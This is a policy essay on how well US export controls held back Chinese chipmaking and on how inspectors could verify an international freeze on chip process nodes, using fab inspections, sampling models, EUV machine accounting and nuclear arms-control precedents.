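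The two figures are consistent. At the $9,346 a wafer that Stratechery lists for TSMC's 7 nm process, $500 million buys about 53,500 wafers. Each wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm², so roughly two thirds of the dies would have had to work for the figures to match, which is plausible for a mature TSMC process. If only 18% worked at SMIC, as in the yield example, SMIC would have needed about 200,000 wafers to make the same number of working dies, or four and a half months of its entire advanced capacity at the end of 2025.

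These dies make it hard to judge SMIC's production from Huawei's sales. The 910B contains one die and the 910C two, so the 1.3 million Ascends that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025 contained roughly 2 million dies. TSMC's 2.9 million dies could have been enough for all of them. SMIC did make Ascend dies in those years, but the total mainly reflects how many dies Huawei had bought. The 2026 and 2027 figures will be a better test of Chinese production.

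TSMC knew which process it was running, but not who would end up with the dies. A cap on one country depends on every foreign supplier knowing where its chips end up. This kind of leak would matter less under a worldwide node freeze, because TSMC couldn't make chips beyond the ceiling for any customer.

### Chinese lithography

China's toolmakers are furthest behind in lithography. In July 2026, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Shanghai Aishengna had delivered its first five immersion machines and that chipmakers were testing them. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a step towards limited commercial use. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (ChinaTechNews staff, 2026) reported that SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first Chinese immersion machines in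 2026.

The news sent ASML's shares down by more than 7% in a day. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that Chinese immersion machines would reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. That forecast could still prove right despite the headline, because five machines are a long way from commercial scale. China's programme aims for five a year, compared with about 130 at ASML, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A machine that works well enough for 28 nm chips may also align layers too poorly for 7 nm multi-patterning.

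Chinese EUV machines are further off. In October, the start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a light source with a claimed 90% of its parts made in China. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use sources of 250 watts or more. A machine with a 15-watt source would take about seventeen times as long to expose each wafer as one with a 250-watt source. The title of Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is a fair summary.

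| Technology | Position in the second half of 2026 | Newest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machine | Five delivered and under test | Commercial scale in the mid-2030s (AI Futures Project) |
| EUV light source | 15-watt prototype | Mass production in 2029–2031 (Li) |
| Complete EUV machine | Prototype that has made no chips (James) | Probably after 2030 (Epoch AI) |
| HBM from CXMT | Growing towards 30,000 wafers a month by the end of the year | 100,000 a month by the end of 2028 (Epoch AI) |

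China also makes simpler lithography machines. According to Ma, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says its dry DUV machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines. These machines could print the coarse layers of a 7 nm chip and free SMIC's immersion machines for the fine ones.

### HBM from CXMT

CXMT is catching up faster than China's lithography firms. According to Patel and colleagues, it hired engineers from Korean and American memory makers and learned individual process steps from foreign toolmakers. Epoch AI expects CXMT's HBM output to grow quickly, though Chinese HBM is still two generations behind the best.

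In Epoch AI's model, NVIDIA would produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 if Huawei used only Chinese HBM. NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028, NVIDIA has only 11 times as much HBM, but its chips provide 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so it still produces about 100 times as much in total. Memory has therefore limited the number of Huawei's AI chips more than SMIC's process has, but the process becomes much more important as the memory shortage eases.

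Epoch AI roughly estimates that, even with very fast growth in Chinese memory production, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to produce in 2028.

### Did the controls work?

Supporters of the controls cite these gaps in quality and quantity as evidence that they work. Epoch AI concludes that the controls made Huawei's progress much harder, slower and more expensive. Patel and colleagues point out that in trade talks, China asked the US to relax the limits on HBM but not those on lithography tools or access to TSMC. The request suggests that the HBM limits are hurting China, since governments don't usually use their bargaining power against restrictions that cause them no trouble.

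Critics reply that the controls funded the industry they were supposed to hold back. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports a finding that Chinese companies benefited from them. The mechanism is plausible, because a Chinese AI company that can't buy from NVIDIA has to buy from Huawei or Cambricon, which in turn have to buy from SMIC. SMIC can then raise its prices and spend the profit on new fabs. Controls on finished chips create this captive market, while controls on chipmaking tools limit how fast SMIC can expand to serve it. According to Ahmad and Wagner, cutting Huawei off from Western chip-design software had a similar effect. Huawei had to build its own software with SMIC and Chinese universities, and has since used it for several generations of phone chips.

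Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology analyst whom Global Times often quotes, told Ma in mid-November that the gap with the international frontier was "no longer wide". Two weeks later he told Tao that the most advanced lithography machines were still a bottleneck, and that the gap between the best Chinese and American AI models could last for some time. The later account fits the evidence better. Five immersion machines and an EUV prototype are not enough for a self-sufficient industry, and some Kirin 9030 phones still contain current Samsung memory.

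The critics are right, though, that the controls have pushed China toward self-sufficiency. China was already working toward it, but the controls gave its toolmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from ASML or Lam Research. They also encouraged SMIC's knowledge to spread to other Chinese chipmakers, and a sanction against one company does less once Hua Hong and Huawei's own fabs can run the same process.

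Patel and colleagues, who want tighter controls, offer the most specific estimate of what Huawei would have made under looser rules. They calculate that with enough HBM for every available die, Huawei would have made 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000, and more than 5 million in 2026 instead of 300,000. The 300,000 figure turned out too low because they thought phone memory was unsuitable for the most important AI work. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million implies that the HBM controls cut Huawei's possible 2026 output by about 70%, not 94%.

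Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100. Five million 910Cs would have equaled about 4 million H100s, or 17% of NVIDIA's output this year instead of 4%. This calculation assumes that the tool controls were still in place and Huawei was still cut off from TSMC.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for a world without controls. Huawei would probably have remained one of TSMC's biggest customers and would now be designing AI chips for TSMC's 3 nm process, and Chinese companies could have bought as many NVIDIA processors as they could afford. SMIC might have had an EUV machine by 2020, but it would have had to compete with TSMC for 7 nm orders. China would almost certainly have had far more computing power for AI, much of it from chips made in Taiwan.

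## Inspecting declared factories

TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC do not hide their fabs, so inspectors enforcing a node freeze would know where to go. Once inside, they would have to work out which process the fab was running. A fab that makes 2 nm chips looks much like one that makes 3 nm chips. Both use largely the same machines and carry wafers in the same sealed boxes on an overhead railway. Inspectors could use several kinds of evidence to tell the two fabs apart, but each kind can mislead, and most expose something the company wants to keep secret.

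Inspectors would need a baseline to compare later findings with. One model is the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (INF Treaty) of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. When inspections began in 1988, each side measured randomly chosen examples of the other's missiles, and its inspectors used those measurements in later inspections. Inspectors of a node freeze could take a few wafers from every permitted process on the first day, measure them and keep them. If a later wafer had smaller cells, the fab would have to explain why.

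### Machines and masks

The simplest check is to compare the machines on the factory floor with a declared list. Inspectors could look up each machine's serial number in the toolmaker's delivery records. The INF Treaty made both sides update their lists of missiles and sites every six months, and a freeze could require the same for tools. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors who found EUV machines would find it fairly easy to tell what kind of chips a site could make. They could then estimate its maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines.

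A tool list shows which processes a fab could run, but often not which ones it is running. Under a 3 nm ceiling, TSMC would need EUV machines for both its permitted and its forbidden processes. Under a 7 nm ceiling, EUV would be a poor indicator, since N+3 matches N6 without it. Upgrades and new software can improve a machine without changing its serial number, so inspectors would also need the service records. A full tool list would also help a competitor estimate the fab's capacity and find its bottlenecks.

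Masks are more direct evidence of what a fab makes, because each chip design needs a new set. A standard lithography machine shrinks the pattern on a mask to a quarter of its size, so an inspector could measure a pitch on the mask under a microscope and divide by four to get the pitch printed on the wafer. A larger number of masks also suggests a finer process, because finer processes usually need more patterning steps.

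Multi-patterning makes measuring mask pitch less reliable. SMIC seems to have printed N+3's fins at a pitch of 128 nm, which would be 512 nm on the mask, and inspectors couldn't tell from that mask whether the fab later halved the pitch once or twice. A fab could also keep its forbidden masks in another building.

The masks contain customers' circuits, so NVIDIA might object to inspection as strongly as TSMC would. Inspectors could avoid the circuits by measuring only the narrow strips between the dies, where fabs print their own test patterns, but a dishonest fab could make those patterns coarser than the circuits beside them.

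### Recipes and records

The fab's control software holds the most direct evidence of its process. For each lot, usually a box of 25 wafers, it stores the sequence of steps, the recipe that each machine followed, and the line widths and alignment errors that the measuring tools found. An experienced engineer could easily identify the node from these records. But a competitor would value them more than anything else in the building, and a fab could falsify them or keep a second set.

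Inspectors could compare the records with totals that are harder to fake, such as the number of times wafers have passed through the lithography machines. If a line has ten EUV machines that each handle 90,000 wafer passes a month, and it finishes 45,000 wafers a month, each wafer goes through EUV lithography 20 times on average. If the declared process has only 18 EUV layers, the fab has to account for 90,000 extra passes a month.

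The explanation may be innocent, because fabs strip and reprint wafers when something goes wrong. But a violator's pilot run of 100 wafers with 25 EUV layers each would add only 2,500 passes, or 0.3% of the total, which inspectors could easily mistake for reprints. Counting passes could therefore reveal volume production on a forbidden process, but probably not the development of that process.

### Unfinished wafers and purchases

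An unfinished wafer is harder to fake than a record. At the right stage of production, its fins or gates are still uncovered, and fabs already have electron microscopes that can measure them from above without cutting the wafer. Wasil and colleagues propose sampling chips partway through production to check for built-in control mechanisms. Inspectors could use the same method to measure pitches and cell sizes. They would have to choose the wafers themselves, and they should bring a reference sample of known dimensions to check that the fab's microscope measures accurately.

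Some wafers would be hard to interpret because engineers often run test wafers through only part of the process, for example to try out a new etching step. A wafer with unusually fine lines may therefore not be meant to become a chip. The earlier sample clause deals with this by counting any test wafer as production. Inspectors would probably have to measure wafers on site, because a competitor could learn a lot about how the fab builds its transistors from even a partly processed one.

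A fab's purchases provide evidence that inspectors can gather without entering the building. EUV and DUV lithography use different photoresists, so photoresist orders can indicate which one a fab is using. Making gate-all-around transistors requires unusual quantities of gases and etching chemicals, because the fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and then etches the silicon-germanium away. Orders for spare parts indicate how heavily a fab is using its machines, because parts wear out faster when more wafers go through.

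New orders could be a good reason for a visit, but they would prove little on their own. Fin transistors contain silicon-germanium too, and a fab could stockpile chemicals before the freeze began. Purchase records also show how fast a company is growing and which suppliers it depends on.

### What a purchased chip reveals

Outsiders can already learn a great deal from a chip bought in a shop. When Huawei released the Kirin 9030, observers disagreed about whether SMIC had made it with a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved version of N+2, and SMIC had published no roadmap to settle the question. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart for paying clients, measured the chip's structures and identified the process as N+3, according to its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. Its engineers have since reconstructed the sequence of manufacturing steps, including the complete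 mask set and the patterning method for each layer.

Ahmad and Wagner cut thin slices through the same chip's processor cores and memory and imaged them with an electron microscope. Some slices run across the fins and others across the gates, because each direction shows a different set of wires. The most magnified images cover a strip only 300 to 600 nm wide. The slices showed both the dimensions that determine density and signs of how the chip was made. The finest wires alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width, which fits a process that halves the pitch twice.

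A handful of slices can also mislead. Ahmad and Wagner meant to cut through the graphics processor's logic, but one cut hit the memory next to it, which they mistook for an unusual type of logic cell until they mapped the chemical elements in the slice. They could tell double from quadruple patterning, but they couldn't tell whether a particular layer had been printed with EUV. A teardown would therefore be weak evidence of compliance with a ban on EUV and much better evidence of compliance with a density limit.

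Small measurement errors matter even for density. Ahmad and Wagner measured a fin pitch of 34 nm on N6, while the usual figure for the process N6 came from is 33 nm. If inspectors measured both the gate pitch and the cell height 3% too small, they would calculate a density about 6% too high. The sample clause leaves a margin of only 7% above TSMC's N3E, so this error could bring an honest fab close to failing. Inspectors could reduce the error by measuring a row of a hundred gates and dividing by a hundred, and by cutting up more chips.

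*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes independent teardowns as one way to check that new chips are not improving in forbidden respects. Teardowns expose little that competitors couldn't learn by buying the chip, but they are slow. Kirin 9030 phones went on sale in late 2025, and Ahmad and Wagner published their findings in June 2026. By the time a forbidden chip reached a laboratory, the fab might have been making it for half a year.

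This check misses chips that never go on sale. A fab doesn't sell its pilot wafers, and a government could put chips from a forbidden process straight into its own data centres. Some cloud companies design AI chips for their own use and rent out computing time instead of selling the hardware. Inspectors would need the right to take chips from production lines and data centres as well as from shops.

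### Announced visits, surprise visits and permanent monitoring

An announced visit is enough for inspectors to count machines, install cameras, collect reference wafers and interview staff. The notice gives the fab time to hide some things. Staff could take away a few boxes of wafers within an hour, but a lithography machine would take weeks to remove, reinstall and calibrate.

Inspectors checking wafers, masks and records need to arrive with little or no notice. The INF Treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at listed sites for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. At a fab, visitors have to put on cleanroom suits and follow contamination rules before they can go in. If the fab could stretch these steps into half a day, the visit would no longer be a surprise.

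The INF Treaty also allowed each country to station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in the Urals, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah. They watched the gates around the clock and could patrol the perimeter, but they could not enter the plants. As Scher and colleagues explain, the inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile, and in some cases X-ray it.

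The inspectors at Votkinsk faced a problem like the one inspectors would face under a node freeze, because the plant had made a banned missile, the SS-20, and went on making a permitted one, the SS-25. The treaty let each side produce a missile with one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, as long as the two stages were not interchangeable and the missiles' other stages looked different. Inspectors could therefore identify a missile by measuring its other stages.

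Chips have no such outward difference. A 2 nm wafer is the same size as a 3 nm wafer and weighs practically the same, so inspectors at the gate could count the boxes but not identify the process. To do that, they would have to open some boxes and have wafers measured. Gate checks would be more useful for machinery, since inspectors could hardly miss the crates if a fab brought in an undeclared EUV machine. They would also notice if a declared machine was moved to another site.

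To monitor the process, inspectors would need equipment inside the fab, such as cameras beside the lithography machines and counters that record each wafer pass. A fab might accept counters more readily than cameras, because a counter doesn't show the pattern printed on the wafer. Inspectors would still have to visit, partly to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

The INF Treaty exempted research and development launch sites from inspection. Inspections under a node freeze, however, would need to include development lines, because a forbidden process would appear there first.

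### How many samples and visits

Two simple models give a sense of how much inspection a freeze would need. In the first, 1% of a fab's wafer lots use a forbidden process. Inspectors choose lots at random from everything in the building, and their measurements always identify a forbidden lot. If they test 300 lots, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one forbidden lot, because the chance of missing every time is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

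Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a general formula for this kind of sampling. If f is the forbidden share and p is the probability of detection that inspectors want, the number of samples is

log(1 − p) / log(1 − f)

With p at 0.95 and f at 0.01, the answer is 299.

In the second model, a forbidden run takes 12 weeks and inspectors visit at random times, on average six times a year. They therefore make an average of 6 × 12/52, or about 1.4, visits per run. If each visit is independent of the others, the chance of no visit during a run is e^(−1.4), or about 25%, so about 75% of runs get at least one visit. The model assumes that the fab can't predict the visits and can't hide the run when inspectors arrive.

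Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumptions | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 300 samples, 1% of lots forbidden | 95% |
| The same, but inspectors recognise only half of the forbidden lots | 78% |
| The same as the first row, but 0.1% of lots forbidden | 26% |
| Six visits a year, one 12-week run | 75% |
| The same, but inspectors recognise the run on only half of their visits | 50% |
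| Thirteen visits a year, one 12-week run | 95% |
| Six visits a year, four 12-week runs in a row | Over 99% |

The last row is the most encouraging for a freeze. To develop a process, engineers have to make wafers, study the results and try again, and inspectors could visit during any attempt.

The sampling model is less encouraging when applied to a real fab. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month has about 90,000 in progress, or 3,600 lots of 25. If 1% of the lots are forbidden, that is 36 lots, far more than a small pilot run needs.

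If the forbidden run instead has four lots and inspectors spread their 300 samples evenly over six visits, each visit during the run has about a 5% chance of picking one of those lots. The chance of catching the run at all is about 7%, so random sampling would usually miss development, though it would find production.

Inspectors looking for pilot runs should therefore target suspicious lots, such as those with unusual recipes or no customer. They should choose boxes from the racks and the overhead railway as well as from the fab's list, because the fab could leave its forbidden lots off the list.

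### What researchers have proposed

Baker's scheme adapts the methods of nuclear inspectors to AI chips. At declared fabs, inspectors would look for unreported chips made on declared machines, and for undeclared machines. To detect unreported chips, they would install instruments on the machines or their power supplies, monitor purchases of materials and watch the gates for undeclared shipments. To find undeclared machines, they would search the fab, check the building against its plans for secret rooms, and monitor purchases and deliveries. Baker wants inspections to be random and at short notice, and would add interviews and tips from insiders.

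The scheme counts chips but does not identify their node. A fab that used declared machines to make the declared number of wafers would pass even if it had moved to a finer process. Most of the scheme's equipment would still be useful for a freeze, but inspectors would also have to measure the wafers.

Baker is optimistic partly because of the record of nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, has found no attempt to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under its comprehensive inspections, although it has repeatedly missed secret sites. This record may make inspections look more effective than they are, since a state that wants to cheat can avoid the inspected facility. Pushing cheating out of declared factories would still help a freeze, because building a second advanced fab is much harder than falsifying the records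 of a declared one.

The number of inspections looks manageable. When Baker wrote, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs. Six visits a year to each fab would total fewer than 480. That is far more than the INF Treaty's limit of 20, but the IAEA was making about 2,900 inspections a year.

Baker also estimated how much production inspections would interrupt. If nuclear plants lose two days of production a year to inspections, the loss is about 0.002% of world output. For AI chips, Baker put the loss at 0.006%, on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that they made up the whole world economy. But the calculation mainly covers chips in data centres. It also assumes that inspectors can check a fab's output without stopping production, and Baker warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

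A fab that sells 30,000 wafers a month at about $20,000 each takes in $600 million a month, so a lost day costs about $20 million. If six visits a year each stopped the fab for a day, it would lose 1.6% of its annual output.

Other proposals are less detailed about fabs. Wasil and colleagues want inspectors to check, through visits or permanent monitoring, how many chips a fab makes and whether they follow any agreed hardware rules. They expect fabs that evade the rules to hide their true manufacturing capability. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using inspections to enforce a maximum number of chips or a list of authorised designs, and using electricity data and satellite images to confirm that a fab has shut down. Confirming a shutdown would be easier than identifying a node. It could help verify that 2 nm lines had closed under a 3 nm ceiling,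 provided they did not share a building with permitted lines.

The most optimistic ratings come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a survey by Scher and Thiergart, two researchers at MIRI. They rate the feasibility of inspecting and continuously monitoring fabs as "High" and think governments could design and introduce these measures in less than a year. They rate tracking raw materials and components as "Medium", estimate one to three years of work, and are unsure whether the materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

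A "High" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle, or that "the world basically knows how to do this". "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. All the estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

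The fab rating also covers an easier task than enforcing a freeze. Inspectors would have to confirm a fab's capacity, find unauthorised production and check that chips contain agreed control mechanisms, but they would not need to distinguish two neighbouring nodes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly rates fab monitoring as possible today, but describes full production controls, modelled on the rules for making medicines, as only near-term.

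*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect production controls to work for now, because there are so few advanced fabs that governments could halt production if monitoring failed. Halting production suits an agreement about AI chips better than a process-node freeze, which is supposed to let fabs keep running.

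### Finer node or better yield?

A freeze on development depends on distinguishing yield improvement from work on a finer node, which is often hard to do inside a fab. To improve yields, engineers run a few lots with a slightly different exposure or etching recipe and see whether more dies work. They develop a finer node by running similar experiments on a finer pattern, and the same people may do both on the same machines.

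Some signs can distinguish work on a new node from work to improve yield. A new node needs test masks with smaller cells, while much yield work leaves the masks unchanged and hardly any of it requires smaller cells. A new node also soon needs a new process design kit, the rules and models that a fab gives to chip designers so that their layouts suit the process. Scher suggests monitoring how designers use these kits and the design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. This would give inspectors evidence from outside the fab, because customers need the kit well before production starts. It would work less well for a fab that made chips only for its own government.

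Other work could serve either purpose. SMIC's N+3 has fins about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times for N6. A taller fin can carry more current, so a fab might develop one just to make its existing chips faster. But a transistor with taller fins can also use fewer of them, so the cell can be shorter. Early fin processes used three or four fins per transistor, and N+3 uses two. N+3 also places the gate's electrical contact directly above the active part of the transistor instead of off to one side, which makes the cell shorter without finer lines.

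With a density limit, inspectors would not have to judge the engineers' intentions, because any test wafer below the limit would be legal. But a fab could legally learn much of what it needed for the next node one step at a time, then combine the steps later.

If forbidden work produces no wafer that breaks the limit, inspectors would have to rely on people to detect it. Scher's methods are mainly for AI research, but several could apply to chipmaking. One is to place full-time auditors inside companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could also register their research plans in advance, and five or more employees from different divisions could sign statements that no forbidden work was under way. Inspectors could also interview engineers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows its inspectors to do at chemical plants.

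These methods would work best against a full development programme, which needs a large team for several years, so many people could report it. A study of a single etching step would be harder to detect, because it might involve only ten engineers, and they might believe they were working on yield.

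## Finding undeclared production and measuring breakout time

Inspectors can measure what a declared fab is doing, but finding no violations there is not evidence that the government has no secret fab. Since inspectors can't search every building in a country, they can only work out what traces a secret production line would leave and look for those.

### The nuclear record on secret sites

For its first decades, the IAEA mainly measured the uranium and plutonium at nuclear sites that states had declared, to check whether any was missing. Iraq accepted these inspections while running a weapons programme at secret sites, and came close to making a bomb. Inspectors could investigate properly only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

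According to Baker, Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities while the IAEA was inspecting their declared ones. The agency missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. All of these programmes were exposed or abandoned before they produced a bomb.

The failure in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement between a state and the IAEA. A state that adopts it has to report much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the workshops that make centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also take samples almost anywhere else in the country, using a cloth to wipe surfaces for particles left by work with uranium.

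Baker found no known case of a state building a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the protocol was in force there. Inspectors used it to find traces of undeclared work in Iran. But few states have tested the protocol, and the IAEA is slow to reach conclusions under it. For 2021, the agency reported that it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with the protocol for undeclared material or activities.

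Chipmaking leaves no residue like enriched uranium, so inspectors couldn't swab a bench to learn whether someone had made 2 nm chips there. But the supply chain is far more concentrated for advanced chips than for nuclear material, which would help inspectors. The duty to report on the makers of the machines is probably the most useful part of the protocol to copy.

### Outward signs of a fab

A full-size fab is hard to hide. It takes a lot of steel and electricity, and construction lasts about two years. The finished fab needs its own ultrapure water plant, steady deliveries of special gases, hundreds of machines and a large skilled workforce. Satellites with infrared sensors can detect its waste heat. Baker mentions a simpler method from nuclear monitoring, which is to look for roofs where snow doesn't build up.

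These signs show that a building is an industrial plant, and perhaps a fab, but not which process it runs. A fab for 28 nm chips also needs clean water and gases. In a country with many legal fabs, analysts would have to pick out the forbidden one.

The table gives rough judgments of how well each sign would survive if a government helped to hide the work.

| Sign | Large secret fab | Small secret fab | Secret line inside a permitted fab | Pilot runs on permitted machines |
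|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building work | Strong | Weak | Very weak | None |
| Electricity and heat | Strong | Weak | Very weak | None |
| Ultrapure water | Strong | Moderate | Very weak | None |
| Special gases | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Very weak |
| Tool deliveries | Strong | Strong | Strong, if the line needs new tools | None |
| Skilled staff | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |

A fab a tenth of the usual size might draw 6 megawatts, as many ordinary factories do. Electricity use will also become a weaker sign of an undeclared fab as machines become more efficient. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, the energy an EUV machine uses for each wafer pass has fallen 57% since 2018, and the company aims to cut it by another 30–40% over the next five to ten years.

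A permitted fab is the best place to hide undeclared production, because it already has a legal reason for its power, water and staff. A pilot run of 100 wafers there would be invisible from outside. Inspectors would have to catch it with the methods they use for declared fabs, or hear about it from someone who worked on it.

### Accounting for lithography machines

Tool deliveries are the sign of production most likely to remain detectable when a fab is small or hidden. For secret data centres, Scher and Thiergart similarly prefer to track AI chips from the factory onwards, because they doubt that inspectors could reliably find the buildings. For a node freeze, the equivalent item to track is the EUV machine, since only ASML makes it.

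ASML would first give inspectors a list of every EUV machine it had delivered, with its serial number, owner and location. Inspectors would then visit each one. After that, Carl Zeiss SMT would report every set of mirrors it shipped, and ASML would report every machine it finished. The mirror sets shipped should equal the machines built plus the spares in stock. Inspectors would follow each new machine to its fab, and the owner would have to report any later move. Baker suggests that inspectors attend the destruction of machines at the end of their lives and leave surveillance equipment running.

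Spare parts need to be tracked too, or a fab could collect enough of them to build or revive a machine. ASML already reuses 90% of the parts that come back from customers and from its own factory, so requiring fabs to return an old part to get a new one would fit its existing practice.

The sales figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Financial performance*. The figures for used machines and the 2026 column come from the company's July results, ASML (2026).

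| ASML lithography machines | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 44 sold | 48 sold | Capacity for about 65 standard machines |
| DUV | 374 sold | 279 sold | Capacity for about 130 immersion machines |
| Used machines, included above | 38 sold | 27 sold | 17 sold in the first half |

ASML shipped its first EUV machine for volume production in 2018. Its yearly sales from then through 2025 add up to roughly 300 machines. This year's output should bring the total to between 350 and 400, few enough that inspectors could check every one in person.

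Each year of delay adds machines that inspectors would have to find. ASML plans to raise its EUV capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85 machines a year, and may raise it another 30% in 2028, to about 110. Even so, customers keep raising their forecasts, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). By the end of 2028, there might be more than 550 machines to find.

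The count would have to be nearly perfect, because even one missed machine could support substantial production. At 90,000 wafer passes a month, the rate from the earlier inspection example, one machine could handle 4,500 wafers a month for a process with 20 EUV layers. If each wafer had room for 60 dies the size of Rubin's and half of them worked, the line could supply about 800,000 two-die processors a year. That is a seventh of the AI chips that NVIDIA will probably make in 2026. A real secret line would produce less, since it would stop whenever its only EUV machine broke down. It would also need HBM, advanced packaging and a data centre that probably drew more than a gigawatt, giving inspectors more chances to detect it.

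Upgrades can raise a fab's capacity without adding machines, so the list would have to include upgrade kits. ASML's newer standard EUV model processes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the previous one, and in 2025 the company upgraded many machines at customers' fabs. A fab could gain up to 44% more capacity this way.

DUV machines are much harder to track. ASML sold 653 of them in two years, Nikon also makes them, and used ones are resold. According to Tom's Hardware, 41% of ASML's machines went to China in 2024 and 33% in 2025. That would be about 280 machines, all of them DUV. Tom's Hardware also mentions reports that Chinese owners are upgrading older DUV machines through the grey market, and a list of serial numbers wouldn't show those upgrades.

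If inspectors lost track of 1% of the world's EUV machines, three or four would be missing. If 5,000 DUV machines were in use, which is only a guess at the scale, 1% would be 50, enough to equip a sizeable fab. Inspectors could track fewer machines by leaving out dry ones, but they would still have to find immersion machines that ASML and Nikon sold many years ago.

This matters more if the ceiling is lower. Under a ceiling of 230 million transistors per mm², a secret fab without EUV is a minor worry, because the best non-EUV process Ahmad and Wagner sketch reaches only 163.6 million. Under a 7 nm ceiling, SMIC is already close to the limit using only DUV machines. A lower ceiling would restrain AI more but be harder to verify.

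A state could also try to build its own EUV machines in secret. China is now trying to build them more or less openly. ASML's first prototype, in 2010, produced only one watt of EUV light, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, and the company needed eight more years to ship a machine for volume production. The newest, larger-aperture type took almost ten years. A follower could go faster by copying, but the project would still need many specialists and suppliers for years, which would make it hard to keep secret.

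### Tips, witnesses and challenge inspections

The IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq, the Security Council had given it special powers. Baker found no state where the agency's ordinary procedures had first led it to a secret site. In Syria, the tip arrived after Israel had bombed the building, and the IAEA took several more years to conclude that it had "very likely" been a reactor.

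Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit spies and follow purchases, none of which an international inspectorate does well. But other governments may distrust an agency's evidence because the agency could have forged it or won't reveal its sources. Inspectors can resolve these doubts if they have the right to visit the site. Baker therefore proposes three ways to find an undeclared fab: intelligence agencies look for construction, suppliers report unusual orders, and inspectors visit suspicious places.

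Visits of this last kind are called challenge inspections. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the accused state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each state would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

A serious weakness of the draft is that every member of the governing council must approve a challenge inspection, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own fabs. Both would keep their own intelligence efforts and might still learn of a secret line in the other country, but they would have no independent inspectors to confirm it.

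Insiders may be the best source of information about a pilot line inside a permitted fab. Scher and colleagues want governments to offer them and their families asylum, and to make any contract unenforceable if it forbids such reports. The IAEA's agreements don't explicitly protect informants. Asylum has precedents, such as a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

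Larger secret projects are more likely to be exposed. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 500 people then has a 92% chance of exposure within a year, and one with ten people has a 5% chance. Assuming independence likely overstates the chance of exposure in a police state, where the same fear may silence everybody.

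Governments could also keep track of chip engineers, but Scher and colleagues count almost 900,000 employees at the main chip and hardware companies. They suggest monitoring the companies as a cheaper option, arguing that a small group of rogue engineers couldn't build a fab alone. That is a good argument for groups without state support, but a government can provide its engineers with a company and a building, and hide what they are doing.

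### Confirming that a fab has closed

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a July 2025 paper from MIRI, rates the technology for detecting new fabs and verifying that a fab has shut down as "High" in readiness, meaning no technological obstacle remains. It rates inspections of working fabs and controls on equipment and materials as "Medium", meaning they still need significant effort.

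The ratings support the paper's plan for a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips. The paper argues that fabs are so large, expensive and fragile that rival states could easily check for themselves that nobody was making advanced chips. This is convincing for a large fab that shuts down completely. A small or hidden production line would be harder to detect, and the paper gives no figures for the smallest fab that satellites could identify.

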